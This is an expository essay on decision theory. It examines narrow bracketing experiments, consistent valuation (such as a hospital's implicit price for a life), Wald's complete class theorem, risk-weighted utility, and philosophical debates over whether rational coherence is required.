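John Broome limits when outcomes can be redescribed as different. As Kim quotes him, a preference between two alternatives is rational "only if they differ in some good or bad respect". If choosing London over Dubai rather than over Singapore makes London no better or worse, rationality requires the traveller to be indifferent between London in the first row and London in the third, so both must have the same utility. If the same holds for the other cities, the traveller's preferences are cyclic again. By contrast, staying at home to avoid mountaineering is cowardly, and that bad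 feature does make the outcome different. The Allais preferences are harder to classify. Someone who gives up a guaranteed $2,400 and wins nothing may feel a regret that she would not feel if she had never had the guaranteed option. If that regret is a bad feature of the outcome, her two preferences may be consistent after all.

Broome's answer gives the axioms some content, but it means that one can't tell whether a person is coherent from the form of her preferences alone. One also has to know which differences between outcomes are worth caring about. This is a problem for anyone who thinks coherence is a purely structural standard. Kim also needs a limit on descriptions, but he bases it on the agent's own values and doesn't require those values to track what is good.

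Broome thinks that without such principles rationality could not constrain the preferences people act on at all. Kim doubts this because he doubts that redescribing the options always restores coherence. If "London, having turned down Dubai" is just a more detailed description of taking London in that choice, Savage's theory requires her preferences among the detailed options to match her preferences among the simpler ones. Suppose her detailed preferences are transitive, but her preferences still form a cycle when she thinks of the options simply as cities. Redescribing the options leaves that cycle in place and adds a mismatch between the two sets of preferences. It restores coherence only if she never had the simpler preferences and cared all along about which city she was turning down.

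## What is gained by treating separate choices together

In a money pump or a Dutch book, a dealer or bookmaker profits from the agent's incoherence. An agent can also lose when nobody is trading against her, because two of her own choices combine badly. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the standard example in 1981. They asked people to look at both of the following decisions before choosing an option in each.

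| Decision | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: gain $240 | B: 25% chance to gain $1,000, 75% chance to gain nothing |
| 2 | C: lose $750 | D: 75% chance to lose $1,000, 25% chance to lose nothing |

*Revealing Choice Bracketing* (Ellis and Freeman, 2020) reports that 73% of the participants chose A and D. Only 13% chose C, so at most 13% can have chosen B and C. Adding the two payoffs gives the following results for each pair.

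| Pair | With probability 25% | With probability 75% |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | Gain $240 | Lose $760 |
| B and C | Gain $250 | Lose $750 |

The unpopular pair has the same odds as the popular pair, but every outcome is $10 better. When Tversky and Kahneman offered people the two rows of this table as a single choice, everyone chose the second.

The popular pair, A and D, is dominated in a slightly different sense from the losing bets of a Dutch book. The gambles in B and D depend on separate draws, so someone who chose B and C could be unlucky in B's draw and end up worse off than if she had chosen A and D. But for any sum of money, B and C give her at least as good a chance of getting at least that much as A and D do. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance. It counts against A and D for anyone who cares only about the possible amounts of money and their probabilities.

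People who choose A and D are bracketing narrowly, which means they make each choice without regard to the combined result. Broad bracketing means choosing among the combined results. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people make risky choices, predicts the popularity of A and D. According to the theory, people avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose, so someone who considers the decisions separately will tend to take the certain gain and gamble on the loss.

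Unlike the students with the job offers, who put two different values on a day of vacation, someone who chooses A and D may be applying the same attitudes to gains and losses in both decisions. Her mistake is to apply them to the outcomes of each decision separately when she will receive their total. The conflict shows up only when she faces a third decision, between the two rows of the table, and prefers the pair she turned down.

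### When narrow bracketing must produce a dominated result

In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (2009), Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that the example extends to almost any attitude to risk, not just to those that treat gains and losses very differently. Their theorem uses two quantities. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the certain amount that a person finds exactly as good as the gamble. Its risk premium is its expected value minus its certainty equivalent, which measures how much expected value she would give up to avoid the risk.

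The theorem concerns a narrow bracketer who has complete preferences, always prefers more money, and has a certainty equivalent for every gamble. Suppose that adding the same sum to every outcome of some gamble changes her risk premium by more than δ. Then there are two independent decisions, with two options each, in which she will choose a combination that another available combination dominates by the amount δ.

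Tversky and Kahneman's gambles show how to find such a pair. Adding $1,000 to every outcome of D turns it into B. Suppose a woman finds B as good as $200 for certain, and D as good as losing $650 for certain. Her risk premiums are

B: 250 − 200 = 50

D: −750 − (−650) = −100

They differ by $150. Suppose she must choose between B and a certain gain of $201, and between D and a certain loss of $651. Considering each choice separately, she takes the $201 and the gamble D. Together these give her a 25% chance of gaining $201 and a 75% chance of losing $799. The opposite choices would give her a 25% chance of gaining $349 and a 75% chance of losing $651, which is $148 better in both cases. Moving the certain amounts closer to her certainty equivalents brings the difference as close to $150 as one likes.

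The only attitudes to risk that escape are those with a risk premium that never changes when every outcome goes up or down by the same sum. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion. Among people who maximize expected utility and dislike risk, it requires a utility function of the form u(x) = −e^(−rx), up to a change of zero point and unit, with r positive. If X and Y are the payoffs from two independent gambles, then

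E[−e^(−r(X + Y))] = −E[e^(−rX)] × E[e^(−rY)]

The agent does best by minimizing each factor on the right, and the choice that does this for X doesn't depend on what she does about Y. She can therefore decide about each gamble separately without loss, as can a person who is risk-neutral. But economists widely agree that constant absolute risk aversion is not the best description of people's preferences, and even an agent who has it can be sure of losing nothing this way only when the gambles are independent. Rabin and Weizsäcker note that if the gambles are correlated, every narrow bracketer who isn't risk-neutral will choose a dominated combination in some series of choices, which they derive from de Finetti's Dutch book theorem.

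For most of the utility functions that economists use, there is also no limit to how much money a narrow bracketer can forgo in two choices, provided the stakes are large enough. Rabin and Weizsäcker add that people are less likely to bracket narrowly when the stakes are very large. They also show that if someone gives weight both to the total and to each separate payoff, even the slightest weight on the separate payoffs will lead her to choose a dominated combination in some pair of decisions, unless her utility function belongs to the exceptional family.

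These results show that such pairs exist for almost everyone who brackets narrowly, though not how often anyone meets one. But a person who makes many varied decisions needs to meet only one such pair for her choices as a whole to be dominated. Narrow bracketing can also make her worse off without a dominated result, because she may not end up with the combination she likes best.

### Experiments on narrow bracketing

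Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated Tversky and Kahneman's experiment in London with 190 people, most of them students. They divided the amounts by 100 and replaced dollars with pounds, so option A became a certain gain of £2.40. In the instructions, they told participants that both choices counted and that the payoffs would be added together. Participants learned a day in advance that they would receive £22 for taking part, so that losing some of it would feel like a real loss. Each person saw one of four versions.

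| Version | People | Chose A and D | Chose B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two decisions, real money | 53 | 28% | 11% |
| Two decisions, imaginary money | 44 | 34% | 9% |
| Two decisions, imaginary money, stakes 100 times as large | 48 | 54% | 8% |
| One decision among all four combinations, real money | 45 | 0% | 38% |

The remaining participants chose either A and C or B and D, neither of which is dominated. The difference between the first and last rows is the best evidence that people were bracketing narrowly, because the money on offer was the same and only the presentation changed. The share who chose the dominated pair was well below the 60% that Tversky and Kahneman had found with small real stakes.

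The researchers also gave a representative sample of Americans hypothetical choices with stakes of hundreds of dollars or more. In Tversky and Kahneman's problem, 66% chose the dominated pair when they saw two decisions, and 6% chose it when they saw the combined options. Education made no significant difference to how often people chose a dominated pair.

In another problem from the survey, people first chose between nothing and an even chance of losing $500 or winning $600, and then between losing $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Refusing the first gamble and accepting the second gives an even chance of losing $1,000 or breaking even. The opposite choices are better, with an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $100. About half of the respondents chose the dominated pair when they saw two decisions, and so did 29% of those who saw the combined results. Rabin and Weizsäcker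 have no good explanation for the 29%. Narrow bracketing can't be the cause, because these respondents saw the payoffs already combined. Adding up the payoffs for people therefore does not always prevent the mistake.

A statistical model of the survey answers attributed about 89% of the decisions to narrow bracketing. But the model assumes that everyone has the same attitude to risk, which is false, and someone who does not choose A and D in the original problem might be bracketing narrowly or broadly. Ellis and Freeman therefore designed experiments that could test each person separately and could also produce evidence against narrow bracketing. Each decision consisted of several smaller choices, and participants were paid according to the total. They divided money between investments in one experiment and between people in another. In a third, they shopped for fictitious goods, and the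 experimenters fixed the value of each combination in advance so that they did not have to guess anyone's preferences.

A participant passed the test for narrow bracketing if she picked the option she liked best in each smaller choice, and the test for broad bracketing if her total was the one she liked best among all the totals she could have reached. Depending on the experiment, between 85% and 100% of participants failed the broad test, even with some allowance for error. Between 40% and 43% passed the narrow test, and about half failed both. When Ellis and Freeman matched each participant with the model that best predicted her choices, 73% were classed as narrow bracketers and 14% as broad bracketers, while 5% fitted a model in between. They take this to suggest that narrow bracketing is a rule of thumb rather than a taste. People may bracket narrowly because they don't know how to combine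 the choices, don't realise that combining them would earn more, or want to keep the task simple.

Kim's standard of local coherence would allow someone to consider only the gain in one decision and only the loss in the other. However, a participant who wanted to leave with as much money as possible had reason to consider the gain and the loss together, because both affected her total. Under the same standard, the popular pair of choices can therefore be acceptable or a mistake, depending on her goal.

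### A consistent price for a life

Treating choices together can also help when no risk is involved and the good at stake is not money. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, gives an example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Robert runs a hospital with a budget of $100 million. He can spend $1 million on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old, or use the money for equipment and staff. The case comes from a psychological experiment in which most people were angry with Robert for even considering the question. But the other ways of spending the money save lives too. In Yudkowsky's list of options, a new $100,000 dialysis machine would save three people.

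Suppose Robert cares only about the number of lives saved, not about money. Yudkowsky argues that his spending must then look as if he put a consistent price on a life. Otherwise, he could save more people by moving money around. To see why, imagine that he has left the decisions to two boards with different limits.

| Project | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life | Board's limit per life | Decision |
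|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transplants | $1.8 million | 2 | $900,000 | $1,000,000 | Accept |
| Infection control | $1.8 million | 9 | $200,000 | $100,000 | Reject |

Each board follows its own rule perfectly, but if Robert moved the $1.8 million from transplants to infection control, the hospital would save seven more people. With any common limit between $200,000 and $900,000, the boards would have made the better choice. In general, if one project saves a life for c₁ dollars and another for a larger amount c₂, each dollar moved from the second to the first saves 1/c₁ − 1/c₂ more lives.

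Robert need not have a price in mind. He may find it offensive to put a price on life and instead rearrange the budget until he can't save any more lives. His choices will still fit some price, and often a range of prices. If he accepts every project below $500,000 per life saved and none above $600,000, and there are no projects in between, any price in that range fits his choices.

The argument still applies if Robert doesn't count all lives equally. Suppose one of his decisions saves two more children and eight fewer elderly patients than the alternative, and two others each save two more elderly patients and one fewer child. Together, the three decisions save the same number of children as the alternatives would have, and four fewer elderly patients. He cannot defend this by valuing children more or less highly, since the number of children saved is the same either way. Consistency requires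 him to use the same rate each time he trades children against elderly patients, but it doesn't determine what that rate should be.

Yudkowsky mentions that indivisible projects complicate the argument, since Robert may be unable to afford the last good one. They also create an exception to the claim that choices that fit no consistent values must be dominated. Suppose he must choose one of three packages, which would save 10 children, 10 elderly patients, or 4 of each. The third is not dominated, because each of the others saves nobody in one of the groups. Yet no pair of values makes it the best. If a child counts for a and an elderly patient for b, the third package is worth 4a + 4b, while the better of the other two is worth at least 5a + 5b. The exception would disappear if Robert could spend half the money on each of the first two packages and save 5 of each group. The argument therefore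 works best for large budgets spent on many small projects.

Robert might also deny that only totals matter. He may think he owes more to Johnny, who is already his patient, than to people who would otherwise catch an infection next year. If the duty to Johnny is one consideration among others, he can treat identified patients as a separate group and weigh their lives against everyone else's at a consistent rate. If he thinks he may not trade the duty for any number of other lives, the argument gives him no reason to change his choices, because he is not trying to save as many people as he can.

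### From pairs of choices to whole policies

Robert compares projects that he could actually fund. A policy also covers situations that may never arise. The statistician Abraham Wald studied policies for acting on uncertain evidence, such as a doctor's rule for treating patients based on a test. Suppose the test has three possible results, with the following made-up probabilities.

| Result | If the patient is ill | If the patient is healthy |
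|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 10% |
| Medium | 30% | 30% |
| Low | 20% | 60% |

A doctor treats only patients with a medium test result. She fails to treat 70% of those who are ill, and needlessly treats 30% of those who are healthy. If she treated only patients with a high result, these figures would fall to 50% and 10%. Her policy is therefore dominated, because it leads to more mistakes than the alternative among both ill and healthy patients.

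There is also no single credence that justifies both of her decisions, though each makes sense with some credence. Suppose both mistakes are equally bad, and let p be her credence that a patient is ill before she sees the result. To maximize expected utility, she should treat after a medium result only if 0.3 × p is at least 0.3 × (1 − p), so p must be at least 1/2. She should leave a patient with a high result untreated only if 0.5 × p is at most 0.1 × (1 − p), so p must be at most 1/6. If one mistake is worse than the other, these thresholds change but still conflict.

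Wald's complete class theorem generalizes this. A Bayes rule is a policy that minimizes expected loss for some assignment of probabilities to the states. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, Wald (1947) proved that, under fairly weak conditions, for every policy that isn't a Bayes rule, some Bayes rule does at least as well in every state. So an agent can use the same probabilities throughout without doing worse in any state.

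The theorem assumes that each policy has a numerical expected loss in each state. In the example, this means counting a mistake after a high result as much as one after a medium result, and weighting the results by how often they occur. Coherence rules out policies that make extra mistakes for no benefit, but the theorem doesn't favour any particular probabilities, so a coherent doctor can still have absurd beliefs. A doctor who is certain that nobody is ill will never treat anyone. Her policy is a Bayes rule, and no other policy dominates it, since any other would lead her to treat some healthy people.

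Wald's policies concern one decision made on different evidence. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) consider an agent who doesn't know which decision she will face. A picking strategy specifies one option for each decision problem that might arise, like a set of instructions for a stockbroker. They evaluate a strategy by the average utility of the options it specifies, weighting each problem by the agent's credence that she will face it.

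An agent who maximizes expected utility in each problem, using the same credences about the world every time, has the best possible strategy according to her own credences and utilities. Any strategy that departs from this in problems she thinks she might face has lower expected utility. This assumes that her choice doesn't affect which state is actual. The result holds whatever weights the problems have. It also holds when learning which problem she faces gives her evidence about the world, provided she updates her credences accordingly.

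This result compares strategies by their expected utility, so a critic could complain that it favours expected utility theory from the start. The authors' other main result, which they derive from a version of Wald's theorem, avoids this complaint by comparing strategies state by state. They illustrate this with a variation on Daniel Ellsberg's urn problem. An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone will draw one ball, and the agent will face one of two decisions.

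| Decision | Option | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1E | £10 | £0 | £0 |
| 1 | 1F | £1 | £11 | £1 |
| 2 | 2E | £11 | £1 | £11 |
| 2 | 2F | £0 | £10 | £10 |

Many people would choose 1E and 2F because they then know their chances of winning £10. But if the two decisions are equally likely, then whichever ball comes out, choosing 1E and 2F pays £5 on average and choosing 1F and 2E pays £6. People who choose 1E and 2F therefore give up £1 on average to avoid unknown odds.

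The alternative strategy does better whether the ball is red or black only if w, the probability of facing the first decision, is between 0.45 and 0.55. If w is lower, it does worse when the ball is black, and if w is higher, it does worse when the ball is red, so neither strategy dominates the other. For the general result, Pettigrew and colleagues assume that the agent has precise credences about which problem she will face, and that these are spread widely enough to make exact ties between options almost impossible. Under these assumptions, unless a strategy almost always maximizes expected utility for some single set of credences about the world, there is another strategy that does better in every state, on average over the problems.

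Suppose someone has an imprecise credence in a claim, and can't settle between 0.4 and 0.6. She might have to choose between £10 and a bet that pays £20 if the claim is true, or between £10 and a bet that pays £20 if it is false. Only the second bet is worth taking if her credence is 0.4, and only the first if it is 0.6. By either credence, a plan to refuse both bets is therefore worse than a plan to take just the bet which that credence favours. On one prominent theory of imprecise credences, she may refuse whichever bet she is offered but may not adopt the policy of refusing both. The theory thus permits each refusal alone but still requires her to coordinate her choices, as the lifelong version of Thornley's policy did with the trips to Boston and Austin.

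Pettigrew and colleagues acknowledge that one may doubt whether such coordination has any value, because the agent will face only one of the problems. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, by contrast, participants faced both decisions and received the sum. Someone who faces only decision 1 can say that what she would have done in decision 2 makes no difference to her winnings. The average matters to her if she has to fix her strategy beforehand, or if she will face many such decisions and cares about her total winnings.

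### Samuelson's colleague

The economist Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague turned it down, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. A hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000. If he wins k of them, his total gain in dollars is

200k − 100 × (100 − k) = 300k − 10,000

He loses money overall only if he wins 33 or fewer. The probability of this is

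Σ C(100, k) / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00044

where k runs from 0 to 33 and C(100, k) is the number of ways to win exactly k bets. His chance of a net loss is thus about 1 in 2,300. The chance that he loses more than $1,000 is only about 1 in 62,000.

Samuelson nevertheless considered the two answers inconsistent. Suppose the colleague maximizes expected utility, and would refuse the single bet at any level of wealth he might reach while playing. Let w be his present wealth and Sₙ his total winnings after n bets. Whatever has happened in the first 99 bets, he would rather not add another, so

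E[u(w + S₁₀₀)] < E[u(w + S₉₉)]

The same reasoning applies to the bet before that, and so on back to the first. The expected utility of taking all hundred bets is therefore lower than u(w), and he should refuse them. Each bet adds to the amount he could lose, so the bets don't cancel each other's risk as he supposes.

The argument depends on his refusing the bet at every level of wealth from about $10,000 below his present level to about $20,000 above it. Refusing means that gaining $200 would add less to his utility than losing $100 would take away. If each extra dollar is also worth no more to him than the one before, the value of a dollar must fall by more than half with every $300 he gains. After winning $3,000, he would value another dollar at less than a thousandth of what it is worth to him now. Hardly anyone has a utility function like this. If he maximized expected utility with an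 ordinary one, he would probably accept the single bet, so his mistake may have been to refuse it.

Another possibility is that expected utility theory misdescribes his attitude to risk. In risk-weighted expected utility theory, which the philosopher Lara Buchak developed, a person may give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. She starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that improvement. Suppose r(p) = p² and every dollar has the same utility. A single bet is then worth

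−100 + 0.5² × 300 = −25

so she refuses it. With this r, the value of a gamble is the average of the worse of two independent tries at it. This makes the value of larger packages easy to calculate.

| Bets in the package | Expected gain | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | −$25 |
| 2 | $100 | −$12.50 |
| 3 | $150 | About $9 |
| 100 | $5,000 | About $4,155 |

Like Samuelson's colleague, someone with this attitude refuses one bet but accepts a hundred. She would accept even a package of three. But suppose the bets come one at a time and she can stop whenever she likes. After 99 bets, her winnings are settled, and if she considers only the last bet, it is worth −$25 to her, so she will refuse it. By backward induction, she will refuse all the others too. She gets the package worth $4,155 only if she can commit to it in advance or keeps judging each bet as part of the whole series.

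In *Advice for the Steady*, Thoma (2017) uses the colleague's case to challenge Buchak's theory. A moderately cautious person faces so many separate risks in her life that, if she should judge whole courses of action over time, the theory will recommend nearly the same choices as expected utility theory. If she may judge each bet separately, she can stay cautious, but her caution then depends on how she happens to divide up her decisions, so it no longer looks like the steady attitude to risk that the theory was meant to describe. Thoma argues that the standard requirements of decision theory bind only agents who want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across contexts, so she does not conclude that everyone must adopt the wide frame.

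Buchak maintains that people who follow her theory can be rational over time and can simplify their decisions in natural ways. A simplification is good only if it leads to roughly the choice that the full problem would have supported, so this defence seems to make the full problem the standard for judging the choice. For the person in the table, one of these bets is worth −$25 on its own but adds about $46 to the value of the package if she already has 99 of them. Ellis and Freeman similarly argue that, because nobody can avoid every other risk, a person who dislikes losses would show little special fear of losing a moderate bet if she considered all her risks together.

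People's choices depend on whether they consider decisions separately or together. In a 1997 experiment by Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters, participants invested less in a risky asset when they decided and saw the returns one period at a time than when they decided for three periods in advance. A loss is less likely over three periods than over one, so a person who judges each period separately has more losses to fear from the same asset.

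### When a wider frame pays

In all these cases, the gain from considering choices together depends on whether their payoffs combine into something the agent cares about. In a version of the job-offer example, a student makes a one-year choice in each of two successive years. In the first year, she chooses Job B over Job A, giving up ten days of vacation for $5,000. In the second, she fills in a form about what vacation is worth to her, and gives up $8,000 to get ten days back.

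| Plan | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she does | $36,500 and 5 days | $28,500 and 15 days | $65,000 and 20 days |
| The alternative | $31,500 and 15 days | $36,500 and 5 days | $68,000 and 20 days |

If she cares only about how much money and vacation she has over the two years, she has lost $3,000 for nothing, even though nobody has exploited her. But if her father is ill in the second year and she wants to be with him, a day off is worth more to her then. She has good reason to pay more for it, and the total in the last column leaves out that extra value. The students in the original experiment did not receive either job, so although their answers conflicted, they had no payoffs to add up.

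Even when payoffs combine, a person may care about each one separately. Ellis and Freeman describe research by Christine Exley and Judd Kessler in which people divided tokens worth money between two strangers. They tended to split the tokens equally, regardless of how much each stranger had to begin with. If they wanted the strangers to end up with equal amounts, they should have given more to the one who started with less. But they may have thought fairness meant dividing the tokens equally, in which case considering the strangers' totals would have given them no reason to choose differently.

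Choices can also affect the same total without affecting each other. A person with constant absolute risk aversion who faces independent gambles cares about their sum, but she can get the best sum by deciding on each gamble separately. Robert's boards could likewise decide separately once they had agreed on a common price for a life. He would need to consider the whole budget only to find the right price.

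## What kind of reason there is to be coherent

Robert had a reason to use one price for a life, because he wanted the hospital's budget to save as many people as possible. Other people may have no such aim. Suppose Nora could reasonably value an hour of leisure at anything from $20 to $40, and nothing in her tastes or circumstances favours one figure in that range over another. She uses $35 when she thinks about chores and $25 when she thinks about overtime. On Monday she pays a neighbour $33 to do an hour's chore for her. On Tuesday her employer offers her an hour of overtime, which she finds exactly as tiresome as the chore.

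| Version | Tuesday's offer | Her answer | Result over the two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet week | $22 for the hour | Refuses | One more hour of leisure, for $33 |
| Costly week | $27 for the hour | Accepts | The same leisure as before, and $6 less |

In the quiet week, Nora would have made the same choices if she had used $35 throughout, so her choices don't reveal that she has two prices. In the costly week, the overtime does reveal it. Any price above $27 counts against the overtime, and any price below $33 counts against paying the neighbour, so no single price fits both choices.

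### A desire for stability

Thoma thinks that Nora has an instrumental reason to use one price only if she wants her dispositions to choose to be stable. Her argument runs as follows:

1. If preferences among whole outcomes are the standard of instrumental rationality, the money-pump argument fails.
2. If basic desires, such as those for money or a short commute, are the standard, someone who falls for a money pump suffers a real loss.
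3. However, she can avoid the loss without having coherent preferences, by departing from them or changing them on a single occasion.
4. Only a desire for stable dispositions gives her a reason not to avoid it in that way.
5. Instrumental rationality does not require anyone to have that desire.
6. So instrumental rationality requires coherence only of people who have it.

Thoma illustrates the first premise with a renter and three apartments at the same rent. Apartment A is small, with a garden view and a five-minute commute. B is larger, with a lake view and an hour's commute. C is the largest, with a view of a brick wall and a half-hour commute. The renter prefers B to A for its size and view, C to B for its size and commute, and A to C for its view and commute. An agency moves her from A to B, then to C, and then back to A for a $25 fee. She prefers A to A minus $25, but she also prefers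 A to C. If she could rationally have stopped at C despite preferring A, her preferences alone can't explain why paying the fee is a mistake. By those preferences, C and A minus $25 are each better than one of the other options and worse than two.

Defenders of the money pump often reply that cyclic preferences are irrational anyway, because whichever apartment the renter takes, she prefers another she could have had. Thoma answers that choosing an option to which one prefers no other is a good rule for people who can follow it, but we can't assume it applies to people who can't, and they may need a different rule. Schwartz proposed one candidate in 1972, which is to choose from the smallest group of options such that nothing outside the group is preferable to anything in it. This rule permits A, B and C, and excludes a windowless apartment two hours away. But if the agency offered all three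 at once and made the $25 fee for A optional, the rule would also permit the renter to pay it. Thoma concludes that preferences among outcomes are the wrong standard.

Basic desires, by contrast, explain what went wrong. The renter has $25 less and nothing she wants in return. They also explain how a preference can be mistaken. Someone who prefers her cafeteria's salad because she wants healthy food is mistaken if she still prefers it on a day when it is mostly sausage. Thoma proposes that it is irrational to end up with less of one thing one desires, and no more of any other, if one could have avoided this through a series of choices that each fitted one's desires at the time. Nora violates this principle in the costly week, because she could have refused both offers, and a price of $30 would have justified each refusal.

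She doesn't need a single price to save the $6, though. She can refuse the overtime on Tuesday while still valuing the hour at $25. Since $35 would express her desires equally well, she does nothing wrong by acting as if she valued the hour at $35. If preferences are defined as dispositions to choose, she cannot act against her preferences, but she can have a different disposition on this one occasion and return to $25 afterwards.

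This escape works only if several rankings can express a person's desires equally well. Thoma argues that defenders of the money pump have to accept this. If only one ranking were correct, and it contained no cycle, the renter's cycle would misrepresent what she wants, and nobody would need a money pump to show it. Thoma also discusses Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, a man who wears a device that gives him electric shocks at one of 1,000 settings. He receives $10,000 each time he moves up a setting. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, but the highest is agony, so he should stop somewhere before that. If he settled on setting 300, forgot his answer, and was asked again the next day, he would probably name a different setting, even though his desires for money and comfort hadn't changed.

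A coherent ranking at every moment would not protect the renter either, because she also needs her ranking to stay the same. She could prefer C to B and B to A in the morning, and prefer A minus $25 to C in the afternoon. Neither ranking has to contain a cycle, but she would still make the same moves and lose the same $25.

A desire for stability can provide this, meaning a desire to make the same choice between two outcomes every time one faces it. Once Nora has settled on $35, the desire breaks the tie among the reasonable prices, and switching to $25 no longer fits her desires as a whole. When she has three or more options, she also needs a desire that her choice stay the same when an option she doesn't choose is added.

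### Who has a reason to be stable

Thoma considers the desire "not uncommon or strange", though she gives no figures, and finds it somewhat attractive to be settled about how to trade off competing desires. People who back down when someone points out a framing effect may want to be consistent, or they may just think they made a mistake. The woman in the interview Kim mentions kept her inconsistent answers. Stability also has a drawback. If the self-torturer has settled on stopping at setting 300 and later gets a single offer to move from 300 to 301, he has to turn down $10,000 to avoid a difference in pain that he can't feel.

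A fixed price also helps people who don't care about stability, because they forget earlier choices and can't foresee later ones. If Nora has forgotten by Tuesday what she paid on Monday, she won't know that the overtime will cost her $6. Thoma mentions this advantage but sets it aside because she is considering agents who know every choice they will face. For ordinary people, this is probably a more common reason to be coherent than a desire to be settled, but it supports a fixed price only where such pairs of offers are likely.

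Michael Bratman's work suggests a reason that doesn't depend on what people happen to want. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on instrumental rationality, he holds that everyone has an intrinsic reason to govern herself, and that intending the means to one's ends is part of doing so. Thoma describes his related argument that "planning agents" are under rational pressure to govern themselves, partly for instrumental reasons. If Nora plans to spend Saturday with her sister, she has to be able to rely on herself not to sell her Saturday. But the price she would accept for an hour on Tuesday doesn't affect this plan. Planning therefore supports coherence only among choices that affect the same plan, which is much less than global coherence.

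Stability does not guarantee coherence. Nora could use $35 for chores and $25 for overtime all her life. Her dispositions would be perfectly stable, but they would form a cycle:

- She prefers having an extra hour and $33 less to her present position.
- She prefers having no extra hour and $6 less to having the extra hour and $33 less.
- She prefers her present position to having $6 less.

She has an instrumental reason to break the cycle because she also wants the $6, but only if a pair of offers like those in the costly week might come up. Gustafsson made the stronger claim that preferences are irrational if they would lead to a loss in some possible situation. That principle is hard to defend if basic desires are the standard, because a loss that never happens doesn't frustrate any of them.

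### Coherence as a requirement in its own right

Some philosophers think that Nora would be at fault even if she could never lose money, because they take coherence itself to be a requirement of rationality. This requirement is hard to state without implying that people ought to have bad attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who intends to stay in power and believes that he can do so only if he intends to kill his rival. If coherence required everyone with that intention and belief to intend the means, and people ought to do what coherence requires, then he ought to intend to kill his rival.

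Broome's solution is a wide-scope requirement, which prohibits the combination of attitudes without specifying which one must change. The man can satisfy it by giving up his intention to stay in power. Similarly, Nora would be required not to have both prices at once, and could comply by changing either. Such requirements usually concern attitudes a person has at the same time. Nora therefore violates this one if she has one price for chores and another for overtime all week, whether or not the overtime costs her anything. She does not violate it if she has a single price on Monday and it falls overnight.

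A defender of the requirement still has to say why Nora ought to comply with it. A reason to be generally disposed to coherence would not be enough, because a disposition can be good to have even if there isn't a reason to act on it every time. Jonathan Way has suggested that someone who intends an end but not the means wastes mental effort, for example in monitoring her progress towards something she won't achieve. This doesn't apply to Nora in the quiet week, because she carries out both decisions.

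Worsnip thinks that coherence affects which options a person should consider. Daoust explains in *Coherence, First-Personal Deliberation, and Crossword Puzzles* (2023) that this view fits a simple model of deliberation, in which a person identifies her options, considers the reasons for and against each, and then chooses. Incoherent combinations are ruled out at the first step. For example, someone planning her day does not weigh the reasons for the combination of going to the park and not going. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Worsnip holds that deliberating this way is simply fitting, so he does not derive the reason to be coherent from any benefit.

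Nora's case is harder than the park case, because nobody can both go to the park and not go, but she can easily pay $33 on Monday and accept $27 on Tuesday. If she considered the two decisions together, it would make sense to exclude plans that use two prices for equivalent hours. But on Tuesday she may be thinking only about the overtime, and then $25 does not conflict with anything else she is considering. Worsnip's proposal explains how coherence matters within a deliberation, but not which decisions she should include in it, which is the question Kim raised about job offers and lunches.

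### Whether coherence adds a reason

In *Why be rational?*, Kolodny (2005) denies that there is any general reason to be coherent. He accepts that incoherent people often have something wrong with their attitudes, but he thinks ordinary reasons account for it. In an example of Daoust's, Luke knows that there is a terrifying flock of turkeys on Quincy Street, yet he believes both that it is unsafe to walk there and that it is safe. His evidence counts decisively against the belief that it is safe. If he gives up that belief because of the evidence, the conflict disappears, and he doesn't need a further reason to be coherent.

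Kolodny also argues that considerations of coherence are superfluous in deliberation. Daoust points out that superfluous considerations are often harmless. A juror who is already convinced after hearing five witnesses does nothing wrong by listening to ten more. Worsnip suggests that the real problem is double-counting. The additional witnesses provide separate testimony, but if someone has conclusive evidence for a claim, the fact that believing it would fit with her view of the evidence is not a second reason to believe it.

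If there is no reason to be coherent, we need to explain why people feel pressure to be. Kolodny calls his explanation the transparency account. When a friend tells Luke that he is being irrational, she draws his attention to what he already believes about his reasons. The pressure he feels comes from those beliefs, which may be false, so coherence only seems to have authority of its own.

A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a problem for this account. A woman intends to kill her boss and believes she can do it only by poisoning the office coffee, but she doesn't intend to poison the coffee. Although she knows she ought to give up the murder, she then decides to poison the coffee. She now intends the means to her end, so she seems to have met some requirement, but she has gone against her own judgment about her reasons. *Kolodny on the normativity of rationality* argues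 that the account fails and proposes an alternative on which rationality does have normative force.

Kolodny's approach also has difficulty with cases in which reasons permit several attitudes. It works only if every incoherent person has an attitude she ought not to have or lacks one she ought to have. If someone needs a can of beans and two equally good cans are on the shelf, her reasons permit her to intend to take either one. Nora's prices are similar. Both $35 and $25 are within the reasonable range, so if her conflicting prices are a fault, it isn't because either price is unreasonable.

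One response is that picking an option creates a reason to stick with it. If Nora's use of $35 on Monday gave her a reason to use $35 on Tuesday, her reasons would no longer permit $25. Broome and others have criticized the idea that intentions provide reasons in this way. If they did, people could create reasons merely by making up their minds, which resembles the problem with the man who wants to stay in power.

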